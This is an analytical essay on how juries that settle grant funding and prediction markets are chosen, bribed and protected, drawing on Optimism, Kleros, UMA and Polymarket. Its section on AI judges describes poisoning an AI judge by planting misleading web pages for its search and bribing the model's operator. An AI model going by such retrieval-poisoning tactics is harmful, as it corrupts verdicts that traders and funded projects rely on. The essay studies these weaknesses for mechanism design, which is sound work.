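On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would pause for at least 12 months. Optimism wanted to concentrate on its core software and business customers, and had found coordinating many separate teams inefficient. The Foundation also planned to propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for the programme, almost 13 times what Rounds 2 to 6 had paid out. Optimism Foundation's *Council Dissolution Proposal*, a later proposal to dissolve a separate grants body, attributed the pause to a similar weighing of costs and benefits.

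The pause is weak evidence about human juries. Badgeholders had last divided money among projects in November 2024, and algorithms were doing the scoring by the time of the announcement. The change of strategy would have threatened even a well-run jury.

In June, on the last day of its governance season, the Foundation also indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the chamber in which badgeholders had voted. The Foundation's *Governance Update #12* describes participation there as low and falling, and attributes this to members having less to lose from software changes than before. The turnout figures would look the same if citizens had become apathetic after losing their say over the awards. The membership had also changed to representatives of networks, applications and users, so the decline is weak evidence of how the original badgeholders would have behaved.

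## Who should judge: experts, random citizens or token holders

Optimism first gave votes to people its existing members trusted, and later to representatives of networks, applications and users. Anyone designing a jury must similarly choose whose judgment counts. Organisers who pick experts assume that finding the right answer takes knowledge. Organisers who choose jurors by lot want the verdict that the affected public would reach if it had time to study the question. Organisers who favour token holders rely on people who lose money if the system fails.

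Suppose a fund has $350,000 to share among 100 software projects, much as in Deep Funding's GG24 round. The experts are developers, many of whom work on one of the 100. The affected public is everyone who uses Ethereum, few of whom could name a cryptography library. Token holders may own a large stake without having read any code.

### Choosing experts by their code

Optimism tested expert voters in Round 5, which paid for work on the OP Stack. According to its design for the trial, an algorithm ranked about 74,000 GitHub users by how closely their work connected them to the OP Stack. Optimism invited the 30 highest-ranked applicants as guest voters, and their median rank was 111. It also used the score to divide its badgeholders into experts and non-experts. 27 guests and 84 badgeholders voted, and 29 of those badgeholders counted as experts.

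Experts were more willing to single out a few projects. By Cervone's counts, about 30% of experts divided their votes very unequally, compared with 9% of non-experts, while 27% of experts and 38% of non-experts spread theirs very evenly. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received 381,000 OP instead of 235,000. The guests voted much like the badgeholders who scored as experts, so the difference probably came from knowing the code rather than from being new to Optimism. But the two groups hardly differed in the research and development category, perhaps because even the experts found those projects hard to tell apart.

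It is less clear whether the experts were right. Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024* reports that 28 people compared the guests' allocation with the badgeholders' without knowing which was which, and that 70% thought the guests' was more accurate. Thirteen of the 28 were guests. If all 13 preferred their own group's allocation, only about seven of the other 15 agreed.

It is also hard to find experts who have no stake in the outcome. More than half of the guests and badgeholders in Round 5 had already received awards from Optimism, and a score based on code contributions favours people who work on the applicants' software. In the example of 100 projects, the person who best understands a cryptography library probably wrote it or a competing one.

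Yeung and colleagues suggest mixing specialists with generalists and giving priority to scores on which both agree. This would limit the effect of specialists' loyalties, but generalists have no opinion of obscure libraries, so most of the agreement would be about famous projects. Their other suggestion, that analysts investigate each project before judges decide, suits the case better because a library's author could explain what it does without setting its share.

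### Drawing lots among volunteers

Choosing decision-makers by lot is called sortition. Lohr explains in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* that the Athenians filled their juries this way partly to prevent corruption, since nobody could know in advance who would serve. Governments now use sortition to select citizens' assemblies, whose members spend several days learning about a policy question before making recommendations.

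An ideal lottery would give everyone the same chance of serving, but most people decline. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that these volunteers include too many people from groups that tend to accept, such as college graduates. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of panel members from each group.

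Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection when some groups volunteer more than others. Suppose that half of a population has a degree, but 80 of 100 volunteers do. If a panel of ten must include five graduates, each graduate has a one in 16 chance of selection and each non-graduate a one in four chance. With quotas on six or seven characteristics, the inequality can be much worse. Flanigan and colleagues examined a panel of 35 drawn from 312 volunteers, where an equal lottery would have given each person an 11.2% chance. Under a widely used older method, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.32% chance. Their method, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance to 6.7%.

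Giving individuals equal chances of selection does not determine which people serve together, and methods like LEXIMIN choose among only a small number of possible panels. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. The paper's faster algorithm worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. This approach is less fair to individuals than LEXIMIN, but it makes the panel harder to predict, which should also make it harder to bribe.

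Optimism learned how much volunteering matters when it tried random guest voters in Round 6. The plan in *Retro Funding 6* was to pick about 100 people by lot from the active accounts on Farcaster, a social network whose software runs on Optimism. Each would have to join a video call, to stop anyone from voting twice. The organisers wanted to avoid drawing from people who had already volunteered, because they knew this would skew the group toward enthusiasts.

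Only 2% of the people Optimism drew agreed to take part. It sent the invitations as direct messages, which one reader said he would have taken for a scam. At that rate, Optimism would have needed about 5,000 invitations to fill 100 places. When it asked for volunteers instead, more than 200 signed up in two days, and it drew 76 of them by lot. Optimism judged this group not significantly different from the badgeholders. A citizens' assembly would have corrected the pool with quotas, but quotas require figures for the whole population, and nobody has a census of Optimism's users.

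Badgeholders and guests produced similarly unequal awards, but Cervone found that they favoured different projects. In the governance leadership category, badgeholders gave more to Optimism's main councils, and guests gave more to other work. Badgeholders had watched the councils closely, so they may have known their value better. They may also have been rewarding colleagues, since Optimism's survey data showed that they trusted one another more than the guests did.

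In another blind comparison, badgeholders and Optimism Foundation employees preferred the badgeholders' awards, while leading delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, preferred the guests'. Optimism concluded from both rounds that familiarity with a subject produces more accurate awards. The second comparison provides little support for this conclusion, because the groups disagreed about which awards were accurate. Badgeholders had kept the right to reduce or cancel the guests' voting weight after seeing their votes, but they counted the guests' votes in full.

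### One draw of ten

A random lottery can produce an unrepresentative panel even if nobody refuses to serve. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that a random panel matches the population on average, but a single panel drawn from a population that is half college graduates could consist entirely of graduates. With ten jurors, the chance of that is only one in 1,024, but smaller imbalances are common.

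Suppose half of Ethereum's developers think tools for programmers deserve 20% of the fund, and the other half think 40%. The average view is 30%, or $105,000. If the organisers draw ten developers at random and average their answers, about a third of draws will have a split of seven to three or worse. A seven-to-three split moves the result by four percentage points, or $14,000. The panel may also leave out small groups. If one developer in ten understands cryptography, a panel of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them.

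This matters more if the same people judge every question. Suppose the jury judges 50 questions to choose among competing models. If the organisers draw ten new jurors for each question, the imbalances will mostly cancel out. If one panel judges all 50, every verdict will lean the same way, and a model with the same leaning will have an advantage that more questions won't remove. But drawing new jurors for each question would require up to 500 people, ten times as many as had logged in to judge Deep Funding's latest round.

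Quotas could guarantee an even split between the two camps if the organisers knew each person's camp. They cannot balance many characteristics at once, because three yes-or-no characteristics already produce eight combinations for ten seats. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women.

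### Odds in proportion to stake

Kleros draws its jurors from token holders and doesn't try to make them representative of the public. People deposit its token, PNK, in a court that handles one type of dispute, and software picks jurors at random with odds in proportion to their deposits. Someone with 30% of the tokens deposited in a court has a 30% chance of getting each seat. The same person can be drawn more than once, so they have a 22% chance of holding at least two seats on a jury of three.

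Kleros lets one account hold several seats on a jury because blockchain accounts are anonymous and free. If it limited each account to one seat, a large token holder could split the tokens across many accounts. One alternative is to admit only people on a register of verified humans and give each of them at most one seat. This should produce a more varied jury, since drawing without replacement generally gives a more representative panel, according to *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025). But an attacker who got many false identities onto the register could take several seats while honest jurors were limited to one each.

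Kleros does not check whether jurors are qualified. Instead, jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit, which should lead those who keep losing to move to a court that suits them. This is reasonable when most jurors can recognise a right answer, such as when a customer claims that a website does not work.

The 100 software projects are a harder case. Suppose three jurors must decide whether a famous wallet or an obscure cryptography library is worth more to Ethereum. Two have never heard of the library and choose the wallet. The third knows that most wallets depend on the library, votes for it, and loses money. A juror who learns from this will vote for the famous name next time. Token holders would lose money if the court became known for bad rulings, because PNK would fall in value, but a slightly unfair division of a software fund is unlikely to affect its price.

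Kleros also does not let jurors withdraw from a case because they have an interest in it. It argues that such a juror is unlikely to be drawn, and that appeals would correct the result. But with 100 projects in one fund, any developer who held PNK could be judging a competitor.

### Open entry and a committee of three

Deep Funding moved from chosen experts to open entry, the reverse of Optimism's change. It invited the jurors for its trial run, then opened the GG24 round to anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name. Because a name shows only that somebody controls an account, the organisers added a committee to read the judgments and accept those with strong reasons. Only accepted judgments would be used to settle the markets.

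*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* names the committee's three members as Devansh Mehta, Conor Svenson and Andrew Coathup. All three had ties to projects that their decisions could affect. Mehta was one of the round's three operators and had personally recruited most of the jurors whose work the committee would assess. The round's own software was among the 98 recipients. Svenson and Coathup came from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories entered the round almost automatically because they were part of the trial run.

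Rejecting a single comparison can greatly change a project's share of the fund, because each project appeared in only about four. The sums may still be small, since an average project would receive about $3,600. Suppose four jurors compare a project with others of equal standing and say that it is worth 4, 2, 2 and 0.25 times as much. The squared-error formula values the project at about 1.4 times the others. If the committee rejects the last judgment because the juror's reasons are weak, the figure rises to about 2.5. A project that would have received 1% of the fund then receives nearly 1.8%, or about $2,700 more. The decision also changes which traders make money.

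The organisers called the committee a stopgap, acknowledged that it "holds significant power" and asked for comments on its design. Any two of its three members could add another. The organisers planned to measure the share of judgments the committee accepted, but outsiders would also need to read the rejected judgments for that figure to be useful to them. A simple safeguard would be for members to recuse themselves from decisions about projects they are connected to.

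Rejecting judgments also cannot add jurors who never came. In most American courts, lawyers may strike some potential jurors from the panel. Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, concludes that this system does not let a litigant guarantee a jury in proportion to a chosen characteristic, particularly one that only a minority of the panel has. A committee that can reject judgments has much the same problem. If two of 20 jurors understand cryptography, the committee can raise their share of the judgments to a quarter only by discarding the work of 12 others. Adding four more cryptographers would achieve the same share without losing any data.

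### Jurors from the funded projects

In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg proposes requiring each funded project to supply a juror, which would solve the shortage of judgments. If 98 jurors made ten comparisons each, they would produce 980, and each project would appear in 20 instead of four. He considers this fair because the projects benefit from the system.

These jurors would share in the money they were dividing, but how much they could gain by answering dishonestly depends on the question. Suppose a maintainer whose project would receive 1% of the $350,000 compares two rivals with true shares of 3% and 1%. Claiming that the smaller is worth three times as much as the larger would take money from the larger and give some of it to the smaller. With 20 comparisons for each project, this would raise the maintainer's own award by only about $7. But claiming that their own project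 is worth ten times as much as an equally valuable rival would raise their award by about $430. The app first asks jurors to choose the three projects they consider most valuable, so a maintainer could choose their own and make several such comparisons.

Barring maintainers from judging questions about their own projects would therefore remove most of the temptation. Dividing money among a project's dependencies is less of a problem, because that money leaves the project whatever the maintainer says. Some maintainers, however, also work on the libraries they would be rewarding. Maintainers' knowledge is harder to replace in dividing this money than in any other part of the round.

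In a later trial, Season 7, Optimism found signs that participants set higher budgets for categories that would benefit them, which suggests that self-interest affects such votes. Only three projects had several voters from the same organisation, and at two of those all the colleagues chose the same algorithms. Turnout was also lower among builders than among governance enthusiasts, which supports Niemerg's view that projects need a reason to take part. But projects that are required to take part could fill in the form without thinking hard about it, and projects that the model excluded from the round would have no juror.

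### Pay and drop-out

Paying 50 of Deep Funding's volunteer jurors $100 an hour to answer all 13 questions, at the full 20 minutes each, would have cost about $22,000, less than Gitcoin's budget for the modelling contest. Citizens' assemblies usually pay their members, and Kleros pays fees to jurors who vote with the majority. For questions of taste, a flat payment for finished work is safer, because it does not reward jurors for guessing what others will say.

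Pay also affects who stays. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out at higher rates than others. Organisers usually keep alternates on standby, and some recruit a complete second panel. Assos and colleagues instead use past records to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas.

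More than half of the people who logged in to Deep Funding's latest jury dropped out, and on a software jury busy maintainers are probably the most likely to leave. If 80% of hobbyists and 30% of maintainers complete the questions, a panel that starts with ten of each ends with eight hobbyists and three maintainers. The organisers would need to recruit about 27 maintainers to end up with eight. Kleros penalises drop-outs by taking part of the deposit of any juror who misses the deadline, but that would be hard to impose on experts who are doing the organisers a favour.

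### Appeals to a larger panel

A small jury can be wrong by chance, and an appeal to a larger one can correct it. Kleros lets anyone help pay for an appeal, rewards those who backed the winning side, and adds jurors with each appeal. A juror who was outvoted in an early round can profit if their vote matches the final ruling. In the extreme case, which Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* calls the "lone voice of reason", one such juror collects all the fees and lost deposits for that round.

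Whether a larger jury is better depends on the people in the pool. The table gives the chance that a majority picks the right one of two projects if each juror, voting independently, is right 75.5% or 45% of the time. The 75.5% figure is the estimate for Deep Funding's direct dependencies, treating the consensus as the right answer. The 45% figure could apply to an obscure library that most jurors underrate. The last column shows how often someone with 30% of the tokens would hold a majority of seats under Kleros's draw.

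| Jurors | Right, if each is right 75.5% of the time | Right, if each is right 45% of the time | Majority of seats with 30% of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 43% | 22% |
| 7 | 93% | 39% | 13% |
| 15 | 98% | 35% | 5% |
| 31 | 99.9% | 29% | 1% |

Appeals correct bad luck in the draw, including a large holder's luck in getting two seats out of three, but they make a wrong verdict more likely when most of the pool shares a mistake. An appeal on the obscure library should therefore go to people who know more about cryptography, not just to more people. Kleros has considered tokens that certify expertise, but Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors* describes problems with relying on credentials and proposes having jurors vouch for one another. Optimism's original badgeholders came from such a system, and their close ties were one reason for testing outsiders.

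Dividing a fund also gives projects uneven reasons to appeal. A project that thinks it deserves another $3,000 will pay for a second hearing, but one that received too much will keep quiet. If the appeal succeeds, the other 99 projects lose about $30 each, so none has much reason to argue against it. The organisers could offset this by also sending some randomly chosen verdicts to the larger panel, including ones nobody had challenged.

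## Bribing and capturing small juries

Appeals also matter because a small jury can go wrong through bribery, which is worse than bad luck. Suppose ten jurors settle a market on one project by each giving it a mark from 0 to 100, and an UP token pays one cent for every point of the final mark. A trader who owns N tokens and raises the final mark by d points gains N × d cents. His cost is the number of jurors he has to bribe times the price of each, however many tokens he owns.

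Suppose the honest marks are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The trader owns 10,000 tokens, so each extra point is worth $100 to him. He pays jurors to vote 100, starting with those who would have given the lowest marks. The table shows the final mark under three formulas. One uses Huber loss, which limits the pull of extreme votes, with a threshold of ten points.

| Jurors bribed | Mean | Median | Huber loss |
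|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 57 | 52.5 | 54 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 58 |
| 4 | 75 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| 6 | 85 | 100 | 93.3 |

If each juror costs $500, bribing one is profitable only under the mean, where it earns $700. Bribing six costs $3,000 and lets the trader dictate the result under the median, where he gains $5,000, compared with $3,500 under the mean. The median therefore deters small bribes but rewards buying a majority. With 100,000 tokens, a single bribe is profitable under all three formulas.

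The trader can own only as many tokens as other people will sell him. Deep Funding's latest round had about $1,500 of trades, so nobody could have earned much on the tokens, but there was more to gain from the fund itself. In the earlier example, a maintainer who pushed his project's weight from 1% to 2% lost $33 on his tokens but stood to collect an extra $3,500 from the fund. If he also bribes the jury to settle at 2%, he makes $33 on the tokens, and any rival who bet against the false price loses money.

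### Deposits as protection

Jurors who can lose a deposit are harder to bribe. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum deposit in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. If a trader can gain G by cheating, and needs a share α of the votes to decide the result, the jurors' deposits in that market must total at least G/α. In their example, six jurors in ten control the median and the gain is $5,000, so the ten must deposit a total of $8,333, or $833 each. If the trader owns 100,000 tokens, the gain is $50,000 and each juror must deposit $8,333. A juror who judges several markets can lose the same deposit only once, so the protocol also limits how many markets one deposit can protect.

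Paying people to check the evidence costs much less than that. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, Liu, Yang and colleagues found that rewards of up to about $120 per market would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets their protocol accepted, under their middle estimate of voters' costs.

The protocol relies on a trusted panel that reviews contested votes and takes the deposits of people who voted for an objectively wrong answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues concede that this penalty is not well defined when a question has no single correct answer. A juror who gives a cryptography library 100 may have taken a bribe or may think highly of it. Most of the questions in Deep Funding have no single correct answer, and its jurors put down no deposit that a panel could take.

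### A bribe that can cost nothing

Some voting systems reward people for agreeing with the majority, as Augur's does. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a way to exploit them that he credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose that voters must say whether a claim is true, that it is in fact false, and that everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward P. An attacker promises to pay P plus a small amount, ε, to everyone who votes "true" if "false" wins. If "true" wins, he pays nothing. Each voter then faces these payments:

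| | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "false" | P | P + ε |
| Most others vote "true" | 0 | P |

Without the bribe, the top right cell would be zero, and a voter who expected the others to vote honestly would vote "false". With the bribe, voting "true" pays more whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, "true" wins, the system pays the usual rewards, and the attacker doesn't have to pay the bribe.

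With 11 voters, a reward of $100 and an ε of $1, the attacker needs only $505 in reserve, because at most five voters can be on the losing side when "false" wins. He can lock the money in a program on the blockchain, so voters don't have to trust him. They don't have to expect him to succeed either, since he pays them if he fails.

A defender can make the opposite promise, offering P + 2ε to everyone who votes "false" if "true" wins. Each voter then earns most by voting for the side they expect to lose. The attack is no longer free, because the sponsor of the losing side has to pay. However, the votes are no longer good evidence about whether the claim is true.

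The attack assumes that voters care only about these payments. Buterin noted that Bitcoin's method of ordering transactions has the same weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest. The free version also requires that jurors be rewarded for agreeing. Jurors who are unpaid or paid a flat fee lose nothing by voting honestly, so a briber has to actually pay them.

### Making votes harder to buy

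Buterin considered having the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in the current one. The attacker would then have to corrupt every later round. But if voters expect him to buy one distant round outright, they have a reason to go along with him in every earlier round. Buterin preferred an idea from Paul Sztorc, who designed the prediction market Truthcoin. Voters put down large deposits, and those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. With deposits of $10,000, the attacker in the example would need a reserve of about $50,500 instead of $505, though he would still pay nothing if he won.

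Voters could also try to cheat the attacker by arranging a narrow win for the truth, with 51% voting "false" and 49% voting "true" to collect his bribe. Buterin explained that this arrangement fails because any voter who prefers the bribe does better by always voting "true", and once enough voters do, the attacker wins without paying.

Appeals to larger panels increase the number of jurors a briber needs. If panels grow from three to seven, 15 and 31 jurors, he must bribe two, four, eight and 16 jurors to win a majority on every panel, or 30 in all. At $500 each, the cost rises from $1,000 to $15,000. But someone has to pay for the appeals, and nobody will do so in a market that holds only a few dollars.

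Adding voters can also make each one cheaper to bribe. Newman (2023) makes this argument in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* about the miners who secure some blockchains. Suppose a corrupt verdict would cost a token holder $100,000 by lowering the token's price, but one vote changes the chance of that verdict by only two percentage points. The holder then expects to lose $2,000 by selling the vote, while other people bear most of the damage.

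Buterin conceded in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), a sequel to the post on bribes, that a large enough attacker can still exploit such systems at no cost. Splitting the token is a defence even against a majority. After a disputed vote, the token splits into two versions, one for each answer, and users choose which to keep using. An attacker who bought $6 million of tokens to force through a lie would be left with the version nobody wants. This protects the voting token but not the money in the market, because a dollar can be paid out only once. Users would also have to care enough to choose a side. They might do so over a stolen fortune, but are unlikely to over the originality score of a software library.

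A secret ballot can deter bribery because a juror who can't prove how they voted can't show the briber that he got what he paid for. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) explain that automated bribery on blockchains works because cryptography can often prove that the bribed party did as asked, so a program can pay the bribe in exchange for the act. One method lets jurors privately replace their votes until voting closes, so a juror can show the briber one vote and cast another afterwards. Hiding votes only until the count, as UMA does, is weaker because voters can prove their choices once the votes are public.

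A briber can get around a secret ballot by making payment depend on the result. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes for following instructions from bribes that depend on the attack's success. Paying for success works badly on a large jury, because each juror can vote honestly and hope that the others cheat. But on a jury of ten whose marks are averaged, one juror can move the result by seven points. A juror could also buy 10,000 UP tokens, give the project a mark of 100 and earn $700 without a briber.

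Deep Funding would struggle to keep votes secret because its committee reads jurors' reasons before accepting or rejecting their judgments. Jurors could show a briber their written reasons, and the briber could check them when the organisers publish the judgments.

### Token votes on Polymarket

Polymarket has the longest public record of contested settlements. It relies on UMA, an oracle where anyone can propose an outcome by staking a bond, which was $750 in the cases below. If nobody objects, the proposal stands. A first objection usually resets the question, and a later one sends it to a vote of UMA token holders. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

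In March 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. According to CoinDesk (2025), the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. The market, which had about $7 million in trades, settled as "yes". Someone who bought $10,000 of "yes" at nine cents would have collected about $111,000. Polymarket called the vote that settled the market an unprecedented attack but refused to give refunds.

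Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that a single participant cast 25% of the votes on the minerals deal. That is not a majority, so other voters must have supported the same answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, suggests that voters may follow a large holder who backs a wrong answer because they are afraid to end up in the minority.

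The dispute over President Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was much larger. Traders bet on whether he would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes, each with more than 92% of the voting power against "yes". The market settled as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

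The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* contrasts that sum with the $95 million total value of UMA's tokens. The comparison overstates the danger, because trading volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, while an attacker's possible gain depends on the contracts still open at settlement. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. The lopsided result is consistent with his account, but also with small holders following large ones to avoid the penalty.

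Estimates of vote concentration differ. The Defiant reports that the ten largest voters account for about 30% of the usual turnout, while *SoK* attributes 45.6% of votes to the five largest wallets and more than 65% to the top 13, enough to pass a proposal. *SoK* also warns that successful attacks could lower the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of the previous year's active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The newspaper didn't report how often those voters changed a result. UMA's foundation said that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

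After allegations of market manipulation, a voter known as Scout lost his place on a committee that votes on behalf of many token holders. He denied the allegations but told the Journal that he regularly bet on disputed contracts while helping to settle them. In his view, a financial stake gives voters a reason to study the evidence, and the alternative is "morons with no conflict of interest". Deep Funding faces a milder version of this choice with its maintainers. Scout's argument is strongest when voters form an opinion before they bet, but it fails when they shape their opinion to suit a bet they already hold.

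Disputes became more frequent in 2026. Mint's article counts more than 1,150 by May, above the total for all of 2025, although Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. Some of the largest turned on wording:

- A contract with more than $60 million in trades asked whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 coins that week but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Voters had to decide whether the date of the sale or of its confirmation counted, and the market settled as "no".
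- In June, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

Most disputes have more ordinary causes than bribery. Liu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA decisions made before June 2026, and in 54% of them voters found that somebody had proposed an answer too early. The number of disputes is therefore a poor measure of how common bribery is.

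Polymarket has changed parts of the process. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,549 official clarifications of market rules in Polymarket's records, and describes a newer version of UMA's oracle that can restrict who may propose an outcome. Clarifications can prevent disputes, but they give whoever writes them influence over the result. On 5 October 2026, Polymarket announced that new markets will be able to take their answers from UMA, from Chainlink, which supplies data feeds to blockchains, or from other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for this change. A price feed can settle a bet on Bitcoin's price without a vote, but it can't settle a bet that depends on what counts as a suit.

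### What a random draw and hidden jurors add

Anyone can send a Polymarket question to a vote by disputing it, so an attacker can choose which question is voted on. In a jury market that draws 50 of 1,000 questions at random, the one an attacker wants to influence has only a 5% chance of reaching the jury.

Sending only a random sample of questions to the jury gives limited protection against bribery, because a trader can promise to pay jurors only if the jury draws his question. His expected costs then fall by the same factor as his expected gains. Scaling up market payouts to make up for the sampling helps him further. If payouts are multiplied by 20, a bribed verdict is worth 20 times as much to him, while the juror's price stays the same.

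Sampling helps more if trading closes before the draw and the jurors answer soon afterwards. The attacker must then buy his tokens without knowing which will count, and has little time to find the right jurors.

A briber may do better to bribe whoever draws the sample. That person could keep an inflated project away from the jury, or select a project once a bribed juror is ready to judge it. A public source of randomness that nobody controls would prevent this, as long as the organisers fix the list of questions and the drawing rule in advance.

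Drawing the judged projects before trading closes also creates a list worth stealing. In markets that share a dollar among the judged projects, anyone who saw the list could buy only the tokens that will pay and multiply their money by up to 20, without having an opinion on any project. Their purchases would soon raise the prices, but a leak would still be worth more than most bribes. In refundable markets, the same leak would only let a trader avoid tying up money in projects that won't be judged.

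Keeping jurors' identities secret, as Yeung and colleagues suggested, makes them harder to approach, but a juror can still approach a trader. An attacker can advertise a reward for any juror who comes forward and proves they were selected. The organisers usually know who the jurors are as well. Mehta recruited most of Deep Funding's jurors himself, so an attacker could have learned most of the names from him alone.

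Deep Funding's three-person committee is an easier target than the jurors. Its members read the votes before they decide, so they can work out what each rejection is worth. In the earlier example, rejecting one judgment moved about $2,700 to a project, and the committee could have justified this by saying the juror's reasons were weak. Drawing jurors at random and keeping their identities secret does not protect the committee.

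### Lawsuits and reputations

A juror who risks exposure will ask for a larger bribe. If a juror has a 5% chance of getting caught, a $500 bribe leaves them worse off on average only if exposure would cost them more than $10,000. An Ethereum developer might well lose that much if colleagues stopped working with them, but an anonymous token holder could lose less by starting again under a new name.

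Polymarket's arrangements weaken legal responsibility further. Its staff used to settle disputes. According to Mint, UMA took over in early 2022, around the time Polymarket settled a case with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and the change supported Polymarket's claim to be an offshore platform. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes.

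Courts may not accept Polymarket's settlement process. Traders sued the company over the Strategy ruling, alleging that the process is open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, July 2026). Polymarket also has a commercial reason to improve, because it is trying to persuade American regulators and customers that its new US business is more disciplined (AP, *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, 2026). But these pressures affect the company rather than the anonymous voters, and they come after the payout.

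A grant programme faces less legal risk, since a project that receives too little can rarely prove what it deserved. Its main protection against bribery is that its jurors are publicly named and work in a small community, where taking a bribe could damage their careers. Public names also give bribers a list of people to contact, so organisers might hide the names until the verdicts are final and then publish them.

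### AI systems as judges

An AI judge has no bank account to receive a bribe, and it can settle a question for less than a cent. Kota (2026) reports in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that UMA's own AI system costs about $0.005 per question and is roughly 90% accurate. Chainlink's test system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency.

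Kota tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose staff settle its markets. Each model read the same web sources. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have been right 59% of the time. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76% because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. The vote improved accuracy by only one percentage point because the models tended to make the same mistakes (the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69). Kota used small or older models. Stronger ones would probably be more accurate, but they may still make the same mistakes as one another.

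Kota therefore proposes letting the models settle only questions on which they all agree with high confidence. These made up 47% of the set, and the models were right on 97.9% of them. By subtraction, the models' vote was right on only about 71% of the others, which would go to people. A human jury would still decide the questions that most need protection against bribes, though its smaller workload would leave money to pay its members better.

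In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes, with web access limited to information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with token holders, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "no" to the question about Ukraine's minerals would have been marked wrong.

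An attacker can also manipulate an AI judge without paying anyone. Kota's system used up to ten web pages per question, so an attacker with a large position could publish misleading pages where the search would find them. With a copy of the model, the attacker could test those pages privately first. The operator who chooses the model, instructions and search tool can influence every verdict, and is therefore the person worth bribing.

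Replacing a jury that divides money among projects with an AI judge would also remove the human judgment that the market exists to predict, leaving the traders as models guessing another model's output. A more limited use of AI would be to compare each juror's verdict with forecasts from several models and send verdicts that differ widely from the forecasts to a second panel. This would often flag bribed verdicts, but it would also flag a juror who knew something about a cryptography library that every model had missed. A large gap should therefore lead to another hearing by people, not an automatic rejection.

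## Models that predict the jurors rather than the value

Prices in a jury-settled market can differ from what projects are worth even when nobody takes a bribe, because traders earn money by predicting what the jurors will decide. Yeung and colleagues write w for a project's true weight and b for the juror bias. In this notation, a perfectly informed trader buys or sells until the price is w + b.

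Suppose a cryptography library deserves 3% of the credit for Ethereum, but jurors who seldom read cryptographic code give it 2%. Its token pays two cents. A trader who knows the library's value and keeps buying until the price reaches three cents loses money to one who also knows how the jurors judge. Since the shares have to add up to 100%, other projects get the percentage point the library loses.

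### What secrecy removes

Yeung and colleagues expect secrecy about the jurors to bring the price back to w, but traders who do not know b have no reason to assume that it is zero. They still have a best guess about the jurors, so the price settles at

w + the bias that traders expect.

That equals w only if the people likely to become jurors are right on average. Individual jurors have quirks, but the whole pool may also share a bias, and the voting software may push everyone's votes in the same direction.

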